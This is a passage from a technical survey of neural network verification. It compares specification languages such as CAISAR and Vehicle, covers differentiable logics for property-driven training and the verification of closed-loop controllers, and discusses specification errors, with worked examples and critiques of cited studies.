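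*The CAISAR Platform* says that CAISAR passes specifications to existing verifiers without modifying those tools. According to its artifact, however, the developers had to patch the code that reads models in Marabou and nnenum. Marabou's code required all inputs to have the same shape, and nnenum's did not allow an input to appear more than once in the graph. The developers argue that neither patch affects the verification algorithms.

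### Does CAISAR handle several networks?

Cordeiro and colleagues write that it does. In their paper on Vehicle's compiler, Daggitt and colleagues say that specifications in DNNV and CAISAR can contain only one application of one network. Daggitt co-wrote both papers.

CAISAR's own records support the first statement. The announcement *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* says that users could already write specifications about several networks, but CAISAR could not turn them into queries. Version 2.0, released in June 2024, added the graph rewriting that makes this possible "within particular patterns", so the compiler paper's claim is out of date for CAISAR. But the usual objections to merged files still apply to $n_3$.

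Verifiers that accept such a property may still fail to give an answer. In one experiment, the output of one network went into a second, which had to keep its classification under small changes to the first network's input. With a one-hour limit, nnenum and PyRAT timed out and maraboupy returned "Invalid". Because maraboupy had raised false alarms on ACAS Xu, that verdict is not reliable without a checked counterexample. In another experiment, every verifier timed out when checking whether two networks' outputs ever differ by more than 0.125.

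DNNV's support for properties over several networks is less clear. DNNP lets users name several networks, but Shriver and colleagues define property reduction for one network at a time.

### The three languages compared

| | DNNV | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Python's, with no check in advance | Checked in advance, without vector lengths | Checked in advance, including tensor sizes |
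| Quantifiers | `Forall` | "For all" and "there exists", not alternating | "For all" and "there exists", not alternating |
| Several networks | Possible to write | Merged into one file, for some patterns | Separate declarations in the query |
| Back ends it runs | 13 verifiers | 9, including solvers and a testing tool | Marabou |
| Training loss | No | No | Yes |
| Theorem-prover export | No | Not for network results | Agda and others |

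DNNP's published grammar includes `Forall`, so Cordeiro and colleagues overstate their case when they describe it as lacking quantifiers. Their complaint about types is fair. In their 2022 paper on Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues add that a language whose meaning depends on Python is hard to connect to a theorem prover. CAISAR is better placed to make that connection because Why3 already works with interactive provers, but CAISAR lists none of them as back ends for networks.

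Of the three, only Vehicle covers training and proofs about a larger system, while CAISAR is better for checking a verdict with another verifier. Vehicle's documentation page *Verifier Backends* lists other verifiers as "under consideration". VNN-LIB 2.0 could narrow the gap in verifier support, since a compiler that writes standard queries and uses the standard command line should need much less code for each verifier. It would also let CAISAR pass several networks to a verifier without merging them.

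### Industrial use

There is little public information about CAISAR's industrial use. In 2022 Girard-Satabin and colleagues mentioned an industrial model that combined a neural network with a support vector machine, but said they could not discuss it further. *The CAISAR Platform* names the DeepGreen project and the Confiance.ai programme, and describes the industrial cases as non-public. CEA-List says that DeepGreen will apply the research to embedded networks, and lists users at the Technical University of Dortmund and a verification laboratory in Edinburgh. None of these accounts names a property that CAISAR proved for a company, or the verifier that proved it.

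## Turning a logical property into a training loss

Verifiers often find counterexamples because the network never learned the property. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers of handwritten digits on images and labels alone. The networks classified 97.6% of the test images correctly. A verifier then checked whether the correct class would keep the highest score if every pixel could change by up to 0.2, and it found a counterexample for every image tested.

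Cordeiro and colleagues explain that more accurate training does not solve this, because the property begins with "for all x" and most of those inputs are not in the data set. Daggitt and colleagues contrast this with conventional software, which is usually more or less correct by the time anyone tries to verify it.

One remedy is to train for the property as well. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a number, the *loss*, using the loss's gradient (its derivatives with respect to the weights) to choose each step's direction. The property must therefore be turned into a number too, and a *differentiable logic* is a set of rules for doing this.

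### The rules of DL2

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced one of the first differentiable logics made for neural networks. Its main rules are short:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(a - b, 0)$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | loss of $A$ + loss of $B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | loss of $A$ × loss of $B$ |
| $a \ne b$ | a positive constant if $a = b$, otherwise 0 |

At $y = 1.4$ and $z = 0.1$, the two comparisons in the formula "$y \le 1$ and $z \le 0$" have losses of 0.4 and 0.1, so the whole formula has a loss of $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. With "or" in place of "and", the loss is $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$.

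The gradients also differ. With "and", lowering $y$ or $z$ by the same small amount reduces the loss equally. With "or", the derivative is 0.1 for $y$ and 0.4 for $z$, so training pushes four times harder on $z$. This is sensible because the comparison for $z$ is closer to being true, and "or" needs only one true comparison.

DL2 has no rule for "not", so it rewrites the formula to remove it. For example, "not ($a \le b$)" becomes $b < a$, which means "$b \le a$ and $b \ne a$". "$A$ implies $B$" becomes "not $A$, or $B$", as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains.

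Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. The size of a non-zero loss is much less informative, because it depends on how the formula is written. If a specification limits a distance in feet and an angle in radians, an error of 10 feet adds 10 to the loss, while an error of half a radian, nearly 30 degrees, adds only 0.5. Rescaling one of the comparisons changes what the network learns, even though the property stays the same.

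### Truth values and margins

Fuzzy logics, which are much older than DL2, give each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two values. In product logic it multiplies them, and in Łukasiewicz logic it computes $\max(a + b - 1, 0)$. For truth values of 0.6 and 0.9, the results are 0.6, 0.54 and 0.5.

Fischer and colleagues show how the Łukasiewicz rule for conjunction can stall training. If two statements each have truth value 0.2, their conjunction has truth value 0. Raising either value slightly still gives 0, so the gradient is zero and provides no direction for training.

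Comparisons also cause trouble, because their truth values have to fit between 0 and 1. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives "$a \le b$" the truth value $1 - (a-b)/(a+b)$ for non-negative numbers with $a > b$. At $y = 1.4$, "$y \le 1$" gets about 0.83. But "$z \le 0$" gets 0 at every positive $z$, so the value doesn't show whether $z$ is getting closer to 0.

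Another approach uses signal temporal logic (STL), a language for properties of signals over time. Its *robustness* is a signed margin, positive when a statement is true and negative when it is false. The margin of "$a \le b$" is $b - a$, "and" takes the smaller margin, and "or" takes the larger. Our two comparisons have margins of −0.4 and −0.1, so joining them with "and" gives −0.4. Training minimizes the negative of the margin, and it can keep raising the margin after the statement becomes true.

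Taking the smaller margin ignores the other comparison. In 2020 Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas therefore proposed a smoothed version, with a parameter that controls how closely it follows the minimum. With the parameter at 5, it gives −0.395 in the example instead of −0.4, and both comparisons influence the result.

The 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues adds Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which smooths the same operations in a different way. QLL works with losses, so a violation is positive, and its "and" is

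$$\frac{1}{p}\ln\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right).$$

With $p = 5$, losses of 0.4 and 0.1 combine to 0.44. About 82% of the gradient goes to the larger loss and 18% to the smaller. As $p$ grows, the combined loss approaches the larger of the two.

### Why no translation has every good quality

Ideally, these rules give "$A$ and $A$" the same value as $A$, so that repeating a requirement doesn't change the training. The grouping of a long list of "and"s should not matter either. Each part should also always influence the result, a property called *shadow-lifting*, so that training can improve all of them.

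Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation has all three. A short argument shows why, if shadow-lifting means that raising either part always raises the result. Write $\circ$ for "and", take two different values $a$ and $b$, and let $c = a \circ b$. Then

$$a \circ c = a \circ (a \circ b) = (a \circ a) \circ b = a \circ b = c = c \circ c.$$

Since $a \circ c = c \circ c$, and raising the first part would have raised the result, $a$ must equal $c$. The same calculation from the other side gives $b = c$. So $a = b$, which is a contradiction.

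| Logic | "$A$ and $A$" | Grouping is irrelevant | Each part has influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | $2A$ | yes | yes |
| Gödel | $A$ | yes | no |
| Product | $A^2$ | yes | yes |
| STL, exact | $A$ | yes | no |
| STL, smoothed | $A$ | no | yes |
| QLL | $A + (\ln 2)/p$ | yes | yes |

DL2 guarantees that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. The drawback is that the loss is flat wherever the formula holds, so it doesn't measure how close the network is to a violation.

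Affeldt and colleagues checked much of this in Rocq, an interactive theorem prover. They defined seven logics in one framework and proved shadow-lifting for product logic, DL2 and smoothed STL when all the other parts have the same non-zero value. Their arguments that the other logics lack it are only on paper. The original paper had only sketched the STL proof and left out some cases. The proof needed L'Hôpital's rule, which they added to Rocq's mathematical library. They also found errors in their own earlier scaling of fuzzy comparisons, which had seemed too obvious to need a proof.

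The formalisation leaves out "for all" and "there exists", so it translates a formula only at a single input. Training for a whole region needs a further step.

### Searching for the worst input

To train for "for all x in this region", the usual method looks for the input with the largest loss and trains on that. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\text{average over the data of}\; \Big[\, L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \max_{x' \in R} L_\varphi(x') \Big],$$

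where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_\varphi$ is the loss for the property, and $R$ is the region, often a box around a training input. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and the property.

Suppose a network with one weight computes $f(x) = wx$, with $w = 0.7$, and the property requires $f(x) \le 1$ for every $x$ from 0 to 2. At the training input $x = 1$, the output is 0.7, which satisfies the bound. The worst input is $x = 2$, where the output is 1.4 and DL2's loss is 0.4. The loss there is $2w - 1$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is 2. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 therefore lowers $w$ to 0.5, and the property then holds on the whole interval.

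Researchers usually search for the worst input with *projected gradient descent*, the standard method of adversarial training. It repeatedly moves $x$ a little in the direction that raises the loss, and if $x$ leaves the region, moves it back to the nearest point inside. In the example, a search from $x = 1$ with DL2's loss stays there because the loss is zero on both sides. With STL's margin, the search raises $0.7x - 1$, which increases with $x$, so it reaches $x = 2$.

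Fischer and colleagues avoid the flat region by searching with the loss of the *negated* property, $f(x) > 1$. This loss guides the search upwards from $x = 1$, but it becomes flat just past $x = 1.43$, where the first violations occur, so the search may stop at a mild violation. The 2026 comparison instead uses the loss of the property itself as its objective. Flinkow and colleagues suggest vanishing gradients as one reason for DL2's weaker results, so DL2 may perform better with its original search than it did in the comparison.

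The loss has no term for leaving the input box. Fischer and colleagues found that if it does, the two terms can have very different sizes, and the optimiser reduces one but not the other. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) extends the method from small boxes around data points to preconditions that set constant bounds on each input, such as those of ACAS Xu. The extended method cannot handle a bound on one input that depends on another, as in the original properties of the drone in the paper's case study.

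### Where the trained property and the verified one can differ

Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found discrepancies between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness. The names of properties can also mislead. In the 2026 experiments, "strong classification robustness" requires only that the correct class score at or above some threshold. Another class may still score higher, so a network can have this property and still change its classification.

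The 2026 paper also shows how easy it is to get a formula wrong. Under the paper's own rules, the appendix formula for this property requires the correct class to score *at most* the threshold. The mistake is presumably in the text, not the code, since training for the property greatly increased the number of proofs.

Vehicle is meant to prevent such mismatches by compiling one specification into both a loss and verifier queries. Suppose the current reading for the car controller from earlier sections is 1 metre and the previous one is 0. The output must then lie between −3.25 and −0.75, so under DL2's rules an output of 0 would have a loss of 0.75. The specification already contains the conversion from metres, so nobody has to repeat it in the training code.

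There is little public evidence on how well this part of Vehicle works. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues could not compare their results with Vehicle because its training algorithm was not final. In their August 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues say this part is implemented but do not describe it in detail. The 2026 experiments used Vehicle only for verification and a separate PyTorch framework for training, so someone presumably wrote each property twice.

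Training and verification would still differ even if they shared a specification. Training searches for the worst input in a region and can miss it, while a verifier has to cover the whole region. Training also uses regions around training images, but the experiments verify regions around test images. Smoothing the minimum and maximum changes the formula slightly too. With QLL at $p = 5$, an "or" between two comparisons that are each violated by 0.1 has a loss of about −0.04, which would count as true. QLL's theorem linking the sign of the loss to the truth of the formula applies only to the exact minimum and maximum.

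### Does training lead to more proofs?

The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues is the most useful here because it measures proofs. They compared QLL with six other logics on digits, images of clothing and photographs of dice. The networks had only two small convolutional layers, to keep verification feasible. The researchers trained with five random seeds, did not tune the settings for each logic, and gave the verifier Marabou 30 seconds per query. This table shows the average percentage of test cases proved, with the smoothing parameter at 5 for STL and QLL:

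| Property | Ordinary training | DL2 | STL | QLL | Accuracy, ordinary → QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit scores highest | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 97.6 → 96.1 |
| Correct digit scores at least 0.7 | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 97.6 → 97.5 |
| Clothing and footwear not confused | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 | 87.4 → 85.2 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite die faces | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 | 83.8 → 82.5 |

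Training for a property can greatly increase the share of proofs, and here it lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. But the benefit depends heavily on the logic and the property. Training with the four fuzzy logics produced no proofs for the property in the first row. Results also vary between runs, and QLL's 46.0% in that row has a standard deviation of 23.2 points. The verifier left another 30% of QLL's cases undecided.

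Flinkow and colleagues overstate their results when they write that QLL consistently beats the other logics. STL ties with QLL in the second row. On a further property, that the network never predicts two opposite faces of a die together, STL reached 73.5% and QLL 69.7% with the same parameter. The dice test set has only 68 images, so the gap between STL and QLL in the last row is about three images.

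The clothing property puts five of the data set's ten classes under clothing and three under footwear, leaving out bags and trousers. It requires nothing for images from those two classes, so it is trivially true for them. They make up about a fifth of the images, which probably explains why ordinary training scored exactly 19.0% with every seed. Without them, the property would be proved for roughly 84% of the remaining images with QLL, 15% with DL2 and none with ordinary training.

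Proofs also give very different results from attacks, the usual way to evaluate such training. For the property in the first row, networks trained with fuzzy logics withstood 92% to 95% of attacks that used the same logic's loss, but fewer than 1% of attacks that used QLL's loss. The first attacks had mostly failed because their loss gave poor search directions, and training had hardly made the networks more robust.

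This calls for caution about earlier results, which relied on random samples or attacks. In the 2025 study, Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers to keep output changes within 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. The share of images that withstood an attack rose from 0.49% to about 92% with either DL2 or a fuzzy logic, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2 and to 86.3% with the fuzzy logic.

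They also trained a controller that steers a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. One property requires a moderate output when the drone is near its intended path and at a suitable angle. The ordinary network failed under every attack, while the one trained with DL2 withstood 95.3% of them. Training with DL2 raised the typical prediction error from about 3% to 9% of the output's full range. Some of this increase may be unavoidable, since the training data need not satisfy the property.

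Training for a property doesn't always reduce accuracy. Fischer and colleagues trained an image classifier with labels for only a fifth of the training data, and used unlabelled images to teach it that each picture belongs clearly to one group of classes, such as people or trees. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%. In that experiment the property supplied information that the labels did not. However, the search for worst inputs made each pass over the data roughly ten times slower in their other experiments.

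### Certified training

*Certified training* replaces the search, which can underestimate the worst loss but never overestimate it, with a calculated upper bound. During training, it propagates the whole region through the network, as a verifier does, and reduces the resulting bound, which may be higher than the true worst loss.

The toy network from the first section, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, satisfies $f(x) \le 1$ for inputs between −1 and 1. A search finds no violation, so its loss is zero, but this does not prove the property. Simple bound propagation gives a loose upper bound of 2, so the loss is 1. Certified training would keep changing the network, although it is already correct, until the computed bound is at most 1. When the certified loss reaches zero, the property is proved for that region, apart from rounding error. Certified training often lowers accuracy, because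 it favours networks that are easy to bound over networks that fit the data well.

Certified training also handles fewer properties. Its methods focus mainly on robustness within small boxes, because they need tight bounds for every operation in the property. A search needs only a gradient, so Fischer and colleagues could train for a property that limits how fast the outputs change between two inputs, even though simple bounds for it would be very loose.

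The two approaches could be combined. DL2's sums and products never decrease when one of their component losses increases, so upper bounds on the losses of the comparisons give an upper bound on the loss of the whole formula. An "or" would be harder, because different alternatives may hold in different parts of the region, and the bound reaches zero only if one alternative holds throughout. Flinkow and colleagues listed the combination as future work in 2025, and their 2026 comparison did not include certified training.

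## Properties of a controller in a feedback loop over time

A verifier can prove that the car controller from earlier sections gives an acceptable output for every pair of sensor readings, but this doesn't prove that the car never leaves the road. Staying on the road also depends on how wind and steering move the car (its *dynamics*), how long it drives, and a long series of network calls. The car and its controller form a *closed loop* because each output changes the next input.

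VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this kind of property over a small, fixed number of time steps. For ten steps, a user could declare ten copies of the controller, add helper networks whose inputs represent wind and sensor errors, and write the car's movement as equations relating them. This works because the movement in this example involves only addition. Specifying that something never happens would require infinitely many copies of the controller, and the grammar has no differential equations, which engineers use to describe most physical systems.

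Engineers can state requirements over time in *signal temporal logic*, whose margins served as training losses in the previous section. One benchmark, CartPole, concerns a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[8,10]}\big(|x| \le 0.001 \,\wedge\, |\theta| \le 0.001 \,\wedge\, |\omega| \le 0.001\big).$$

The formula means that at every moment between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart is within a millimetre of the middle of its rail, and the pole is within 0.001 radians of upright and turning at no more than 0.001 radians per second. The letter **G** stands for "globally". If **F** ("finally") replaced it, the condition would have to hold only at some moment in the interval. For the car, the formula is $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\infty)}\,|p| \le 3$, where $p$ is the distance from the centre of a road 6 metres wide.

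### Following the system for a limited time

*Reachability analysis* follows all possible runs at once. A tool starts with a set of initial states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, and encloses all the states that the system can reach before the next network call. It then repeats the process from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time analyzed.

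These sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess accumulates. Suppose the car starts at rest in the centre of the road, with no wind and an accurate first reading. Its controller outputs exactly the previous reading minus twice the current one. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and later readings are off by at most 0.25. After one step, the position and the wind speed are both between −1 and 1, and the velocity is between −2.5 and 2.5. A tool that keeps only these separate ranges adds them to the range of the next change in wind speed and computes that the next position is between −5.5 and 5.5, a range that extends far off the road. The true range is −1.5 to 1.5, because the controller steers against the wind that has just blown.

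Better tools therefore use sets that preserve relations between variables, and split the initial set into pieces. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verifying physical systems with software in them, has a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present its eighth edition, in which four tools tried the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. Several benchmarks come in variants, and not every tool tried all of them:

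| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA's total includes the only proof for CartPole, but each of the four initial ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original starting states. No tool solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. JuliaReach could prove that property only after halving the range of initial speeds.

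The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the properties cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds, but proving them can still be slow. CROWN-Reach split the starting states of a quadrotor drone into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove a property of 5 seconds of flight, though CORA needed only 33 seconds. Results have hardly changed since 2025, except that JuliaReach has become faster.

The VerticalCAS benchmark checks whether two aircraft stay apart when a pilot follows a series of advisories, which the ACAS Xu properties do not address. A system related to ACAS Xu advises the pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of ten one-second steps, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses.

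Some tools cannot efficiently follow every choice the pilot could make, so the competition lets them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. If the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the property holds under the first assumption and fails under the second. The property as written is therefore false, although three tools are listed as having "verified" it under the first assumption. The second assumption may not capture the worst possible pilot, because a move that brings the aircraft closer now may lead to better advice a second later.

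### Why ARCH-COMP has no equivalent of VNN-LIB

Teams in this category receive the dynamics as, for example, MATLAB functions, and extract the equations from them. Sasaki and colleagues write that they found it more convenient to share the dynamics this way. The networks come in ONNX and other formats, and the specifications come in a plain text file.

A standard file would have to specify much more than a VNN-LIB query does. Besides the network, it would need the equations of motion, the initial states, the time span, the interval between network calls, and how the network's output behaves between calls. The last item can change whether a property holds. In the benchmarks, the output stays constant until the next call, but immrax can only analyse controllers that update their output continuously. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax therefore analysed a different system and found a violation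 of the property that the other three tools proved.

Plain text also makes mistakes easy to overlook. In VerticalCAS, the time until the aircraft meet should fall by one each second, but the published formula adds one. The text for a benchmark on controlling the orientation of a rigid body gives a set of states to avoid, and the stated aim is to show that this specification does *not* hold, but three tools proved that it does. The entry for immrax reads "falsified" in the results table but "able to verify" in the prose.

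*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that reads the network and the dynamics from separate files. The dynamics can be differential equations or a hybrid automaton, which switches between several sets of equations. Sasaki and colleagues are considering a format like VNN-LIB for the initial states and the property, and perhaps a single file that also describes how the controller and the physical system connect. They hope a standard would make it easier for new tools to enter. The small number of entrants is probably also one reason nobody has built a standard yet.

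### Certificates that need only one step

One can look for a set of states that a system cannot leave, rather than follow the system through time. A *safety certificate* is a function $V$ that defines such a set, for example the states with $V(x) \le 0$. Every state in the set must be safe, and the state that follows it must also be in the set. By induction, a system that starts in the set then stays in it forever. Each condition covers at most one step, so a verifier can check it.

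Suppose a controller moves a system from position $x$ to $0.5x$ at each step, and positions with $|x| \le 2$ are safe. Take $V(x) = |x| - 1$. One ONNX file can compute three numbers from $x$:

$$V(x) = |x| - 1, \qquad V(0.5x) = 0.5|x| - 1, \qquad |x| - 2.$$

The query is satisfiable if some $x$ makes the first number at most 0 and either of the others positive. It is unsat because $|x| \le 1$ makes the other two at most −0.5 and −1. The verifier does not have to model time, since the file contains the controller, the dynamics and the certificate.

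The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP uses certificates that are themselves neural networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, it covers nine control tasks with two models for each, one containing a pre-trained certificate and the other a fine-tuned one, though the 2026 competition used only 12 networks. Each query covers a bounded box of states and has two output inequalities, one for safety and one for staying in the set.

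The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns stability, which means that a drone settles at its target. The certificate is a *Lyapunov function* $V$, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. The queries cover rings $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, presumably leaving out the centre because the energy cannot fall any further there. The designers picked the rings at random, so even 80 proofs would not necessarily cover the whole region around the target.

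The designers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the file contains no sines or cosines. A proof therefore applies to this approximation, and would extend to the drone only if someone bounded the approximation's error.

The query doesn't include the induction either. Anyone who reads "unsat" has to know that the two conditions together imply safety at all future times, and has to check that the certified set lies within the box. If it doesn't, the system could move from a state inside the box to one outside it, where nobody has checked the conditions.

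### A proof that the car stays on the road for ever

A compositional proof also keeps the induction out of the verifier, but a theorem prover checks the induction. The verifier proves a property of the network alone, and a person proves that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore published the original problem, which had a conventional controller, in 1990. Daggitt and colleagues use a version with a neural controller in their August 2026 paper.

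The state consists of the wind speed $w$, the position $p$, the velocity $v$ across the road and the latest sensor reading $s$. With a prime for the new values, one step is

$$\begin{aligned}
w' &= w + \text{wind shift}, & p' &= p + v + w',\\
s' &= p' + e', & v' &= v + c(s', s),
\end{aligned}$$

where $e'$ is the new sensor error and $c$ is the controller's output. The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor error is at most 0.25. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the verified property of the network is

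$$|c(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25.$$

In other words, $c = -2s' + s + d$, where the deviation $d$ is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

The proof tracks the sum $q = p + v + w$, which is where the car would be after the next step if the wind did not change. The equation for $p'$ gives $v + w' = p' - p$, so the new sum is

$$\begin{aligned}
q' &= p' + v' + w' = p' + (p' - p) + c\\
&= 2p' - p - 2(p' + e') + (p + e) + d\\
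&= -2e' + e + d.
\end{aligned}$$

The position, velocity and wind speed have all cancelled out, so $|q'|$ is less than $0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2$ whatever happened before. The next position is $q'$ plus one wind shift, so it stays strictly within 3 metres of the centre. The next sensor reading is within 3.25 metres, as the network's property requires, so the argument can repeat. The argument can start with a car at rest in the centre of the road, no wind and a sensor reading of zero.

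This also explains the strange-looking bounds in the specification. Half the road's width is 3 metres. Wind can account for 1 metre of that and sensor errors for 0.75 metres, which leaves 1.25 metres for the network.

Reachability analysis could never finish this proof by adding more steps, because the model sets no overall limit on wind speed. After 100 steps the wind speed could be 100, with the car steering at nearly the same speed in the opposite direction. That is hardly realistic, and the model also treats the car as a point without width. The theorem is about this model, so an engineer would still have to decide whether the model describes the car well enough.

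### Export to theorem provers

Vehicle can export the network's property to four interactive theorem provers. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof about the car in each of them.

| Prover | Form of the network's property | Uses the cached verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | A statement justified by a call to Vehicle | Yes |
| Rocq | An axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof | Yes |
| Isabelle | An assumption inside a named context (a *locale*) | No |
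| Imandra | An axiom about a function whose contents are hidden | No |

The exported file declares the network as an unknown function with the right input and output shapes but leaves out its weights. When Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle, which looks up the cached verdict and checks the model file's hash again, so the proof fails if someone has retrained the network. The Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues show contains only an axiom, so Vehicle presumably reads the cache when it writes that file. With Isabelle and Imandra, someone has to confirm by other means that the verdict applies to the current network.

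The provers also differ in their mathematics. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions. This translation is sound unless the network uses functions such as tanh, which can give irrational results. Isabelle's types cannot include tensor sizes directly, so Vehicle generates a type for each shape. Support for one prover takes fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, while the training and verification parts take about 64,000.

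None of the four provers checks the network's property, so the user has to trust the verifier, the cache and Vehicle's translation. The appendix to Daggitt and colleagues' paper seems to contain a translation mistake, although they consider one unlikely. The Vehicle specification rescales each reading as $(x + 4)/8$, as do the Agda and Imandra files. The printed Rocq file has `x + 4 / 8` without the brackets, which under Rocq's usual rules means $x + 0.5$. A proof that takes its rescaling step from this file can still succeed, but it describes a car that feeds the network different numbers from the ones the verifier checked.

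Proof certificates could remove the need to trust the verifier. Imandra already has a verified checker for proofs about neural networks, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect it to Vehicle. In Isabelle, a user could replace the unknown function with a concrete one and prove that it satisfies the locale's assumption. However, a certificate for the query would not have caught the missing brackets.

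### A device that doses an antibiotic

The same paper includes a proof about a system that changes continuously. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin based on the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The aim is to prove that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

A standard simplified model treats the body as a single volume of blood $V_d$. A dose $D$ contributes

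$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

after time $t$, where $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. This contribution rises to a peak at $t = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then falls. The proof assumes that the device waits at least this long between doses. All earlier contributions are then already falling when a new dose arrives, so the total can never exceed the current concentration plus the new dose's peak. The network's property is that this sum stays within the limit, and induction over the doses gives the result for all time.

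With the constants in the exported file ($k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, $V_d = 10$ and a limit of 30), each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415. A patient whose concentration is 12 could therefore receive at most about 433 units. Verifiers cannot handle the exponentials, so the specification replaces them with fractions slightly above and below their values, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct.

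Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons using Vehicle's own training tools, verified it with Marabou, and wrote about 1,200 lines of Rocq. They believe the resulting proof is the first of this kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

However, the command in the paper's text sets $k_a$ to 3.5 and $k_e$ to 4.5, while the exported file has the two values swapped. A network verified with the values in the text could give a first dose of nearly 930, which would raise the concentration to about 38.5 in a patient with the exported values. The swap is probably an error in the text, since Vehicle's cache stores the parameters with the verdict.

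Marabou's limited support for strict inequalities also forced some changes to the specification. Above 99% of the limit, the exported version requires only that the dose be positive and below 0.001. At exactly 30, such a dose can take the total to as much as 30.00004. The excess is clinically negligible, but it means that the property in the theorem does not quite follow from the exported properties.

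The theorem also doesn't require the treatment to work. A network that always prescribed a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy every condition. The proof depends on knowing each patient's $k_a$ and $k_e$, which are fixed numbers in the model.

### Differential dynamic logic

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a different compositional method from the 2026 Vehicle paper. Differential dynamic logic describes programs whose steps can include differential equations. A formula can state that a condition holds after every possible run of such a program. The theorem prover KeYmaera X specialises in this logic, so it suits continuous motion much better than Agda does. The wind proof covers the car's position only at separate time steps.

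Teuber and colleagues also obtained guarantees without a time limit. They proved the system's part in KeYmaera X and the network's part with NCubeV, a verifier that accepts non-linear conditions. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Teuber's group joined the two results by hand, so no program checked that both proofs used the same property. Vehicle automates this step by generating both versions of the property from one specification, though the missing brackets show that automation can also introduce errors.

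The two approaches are compatible, because other researchers have built differential dynamic logic inside Isabelle and Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues have not yet tried the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, which need non-linear conditions on the network. They write that existing non-linear verifiers cannot yet read VNN-LIB 2.0. However, five tools solved instances of the non-linear cruise-control benchmark in that format at VNN-COMP 2026, so this may already be changing.

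## Errors in specifications and how reviewers can find them

A verifier checks only the query it receives. If the query differs from what its author meant, even a correct proof gives false assurance, and the verdict looks the same as a useful one. Verifier bugs and rounding errors can also make a verdict wrong, but this section covers specification errors, which would occur even with a perfect tool.

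### Errors in the output condition

The three-class classifier from the section on VNN-LIB 1.0 computes the scores $2X_0$, $3X_1$ and 0.5. It is not robust within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.2), because class 1 has the highest score at the corner (0.4, 0.3). The table shows the verdict for the correct output condition and for four wrong ones. It also shows the result of applying each condition to three made-up lists of scores, where "yes" means the condition counts the scores as a violation.

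| Output condition | Verdict | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: $Y_1 \ge Y_0$ or $Y_2 \ge Y_0$ | sat | no | yes | yes |
| Not negated: $Y_0 > Y_1$ and $Y_0 > Y_2$ | sat | yes | no | no |
| "And" for "or": $Y_1 \ge Y_0$ and $Y_2 \ge Y_0$ | unsat | no | no | no |
| Wrong index: $Y_2 \ge Y_0$ or $Y_2 \ge Y_0$ | unsat | no | no | yes |
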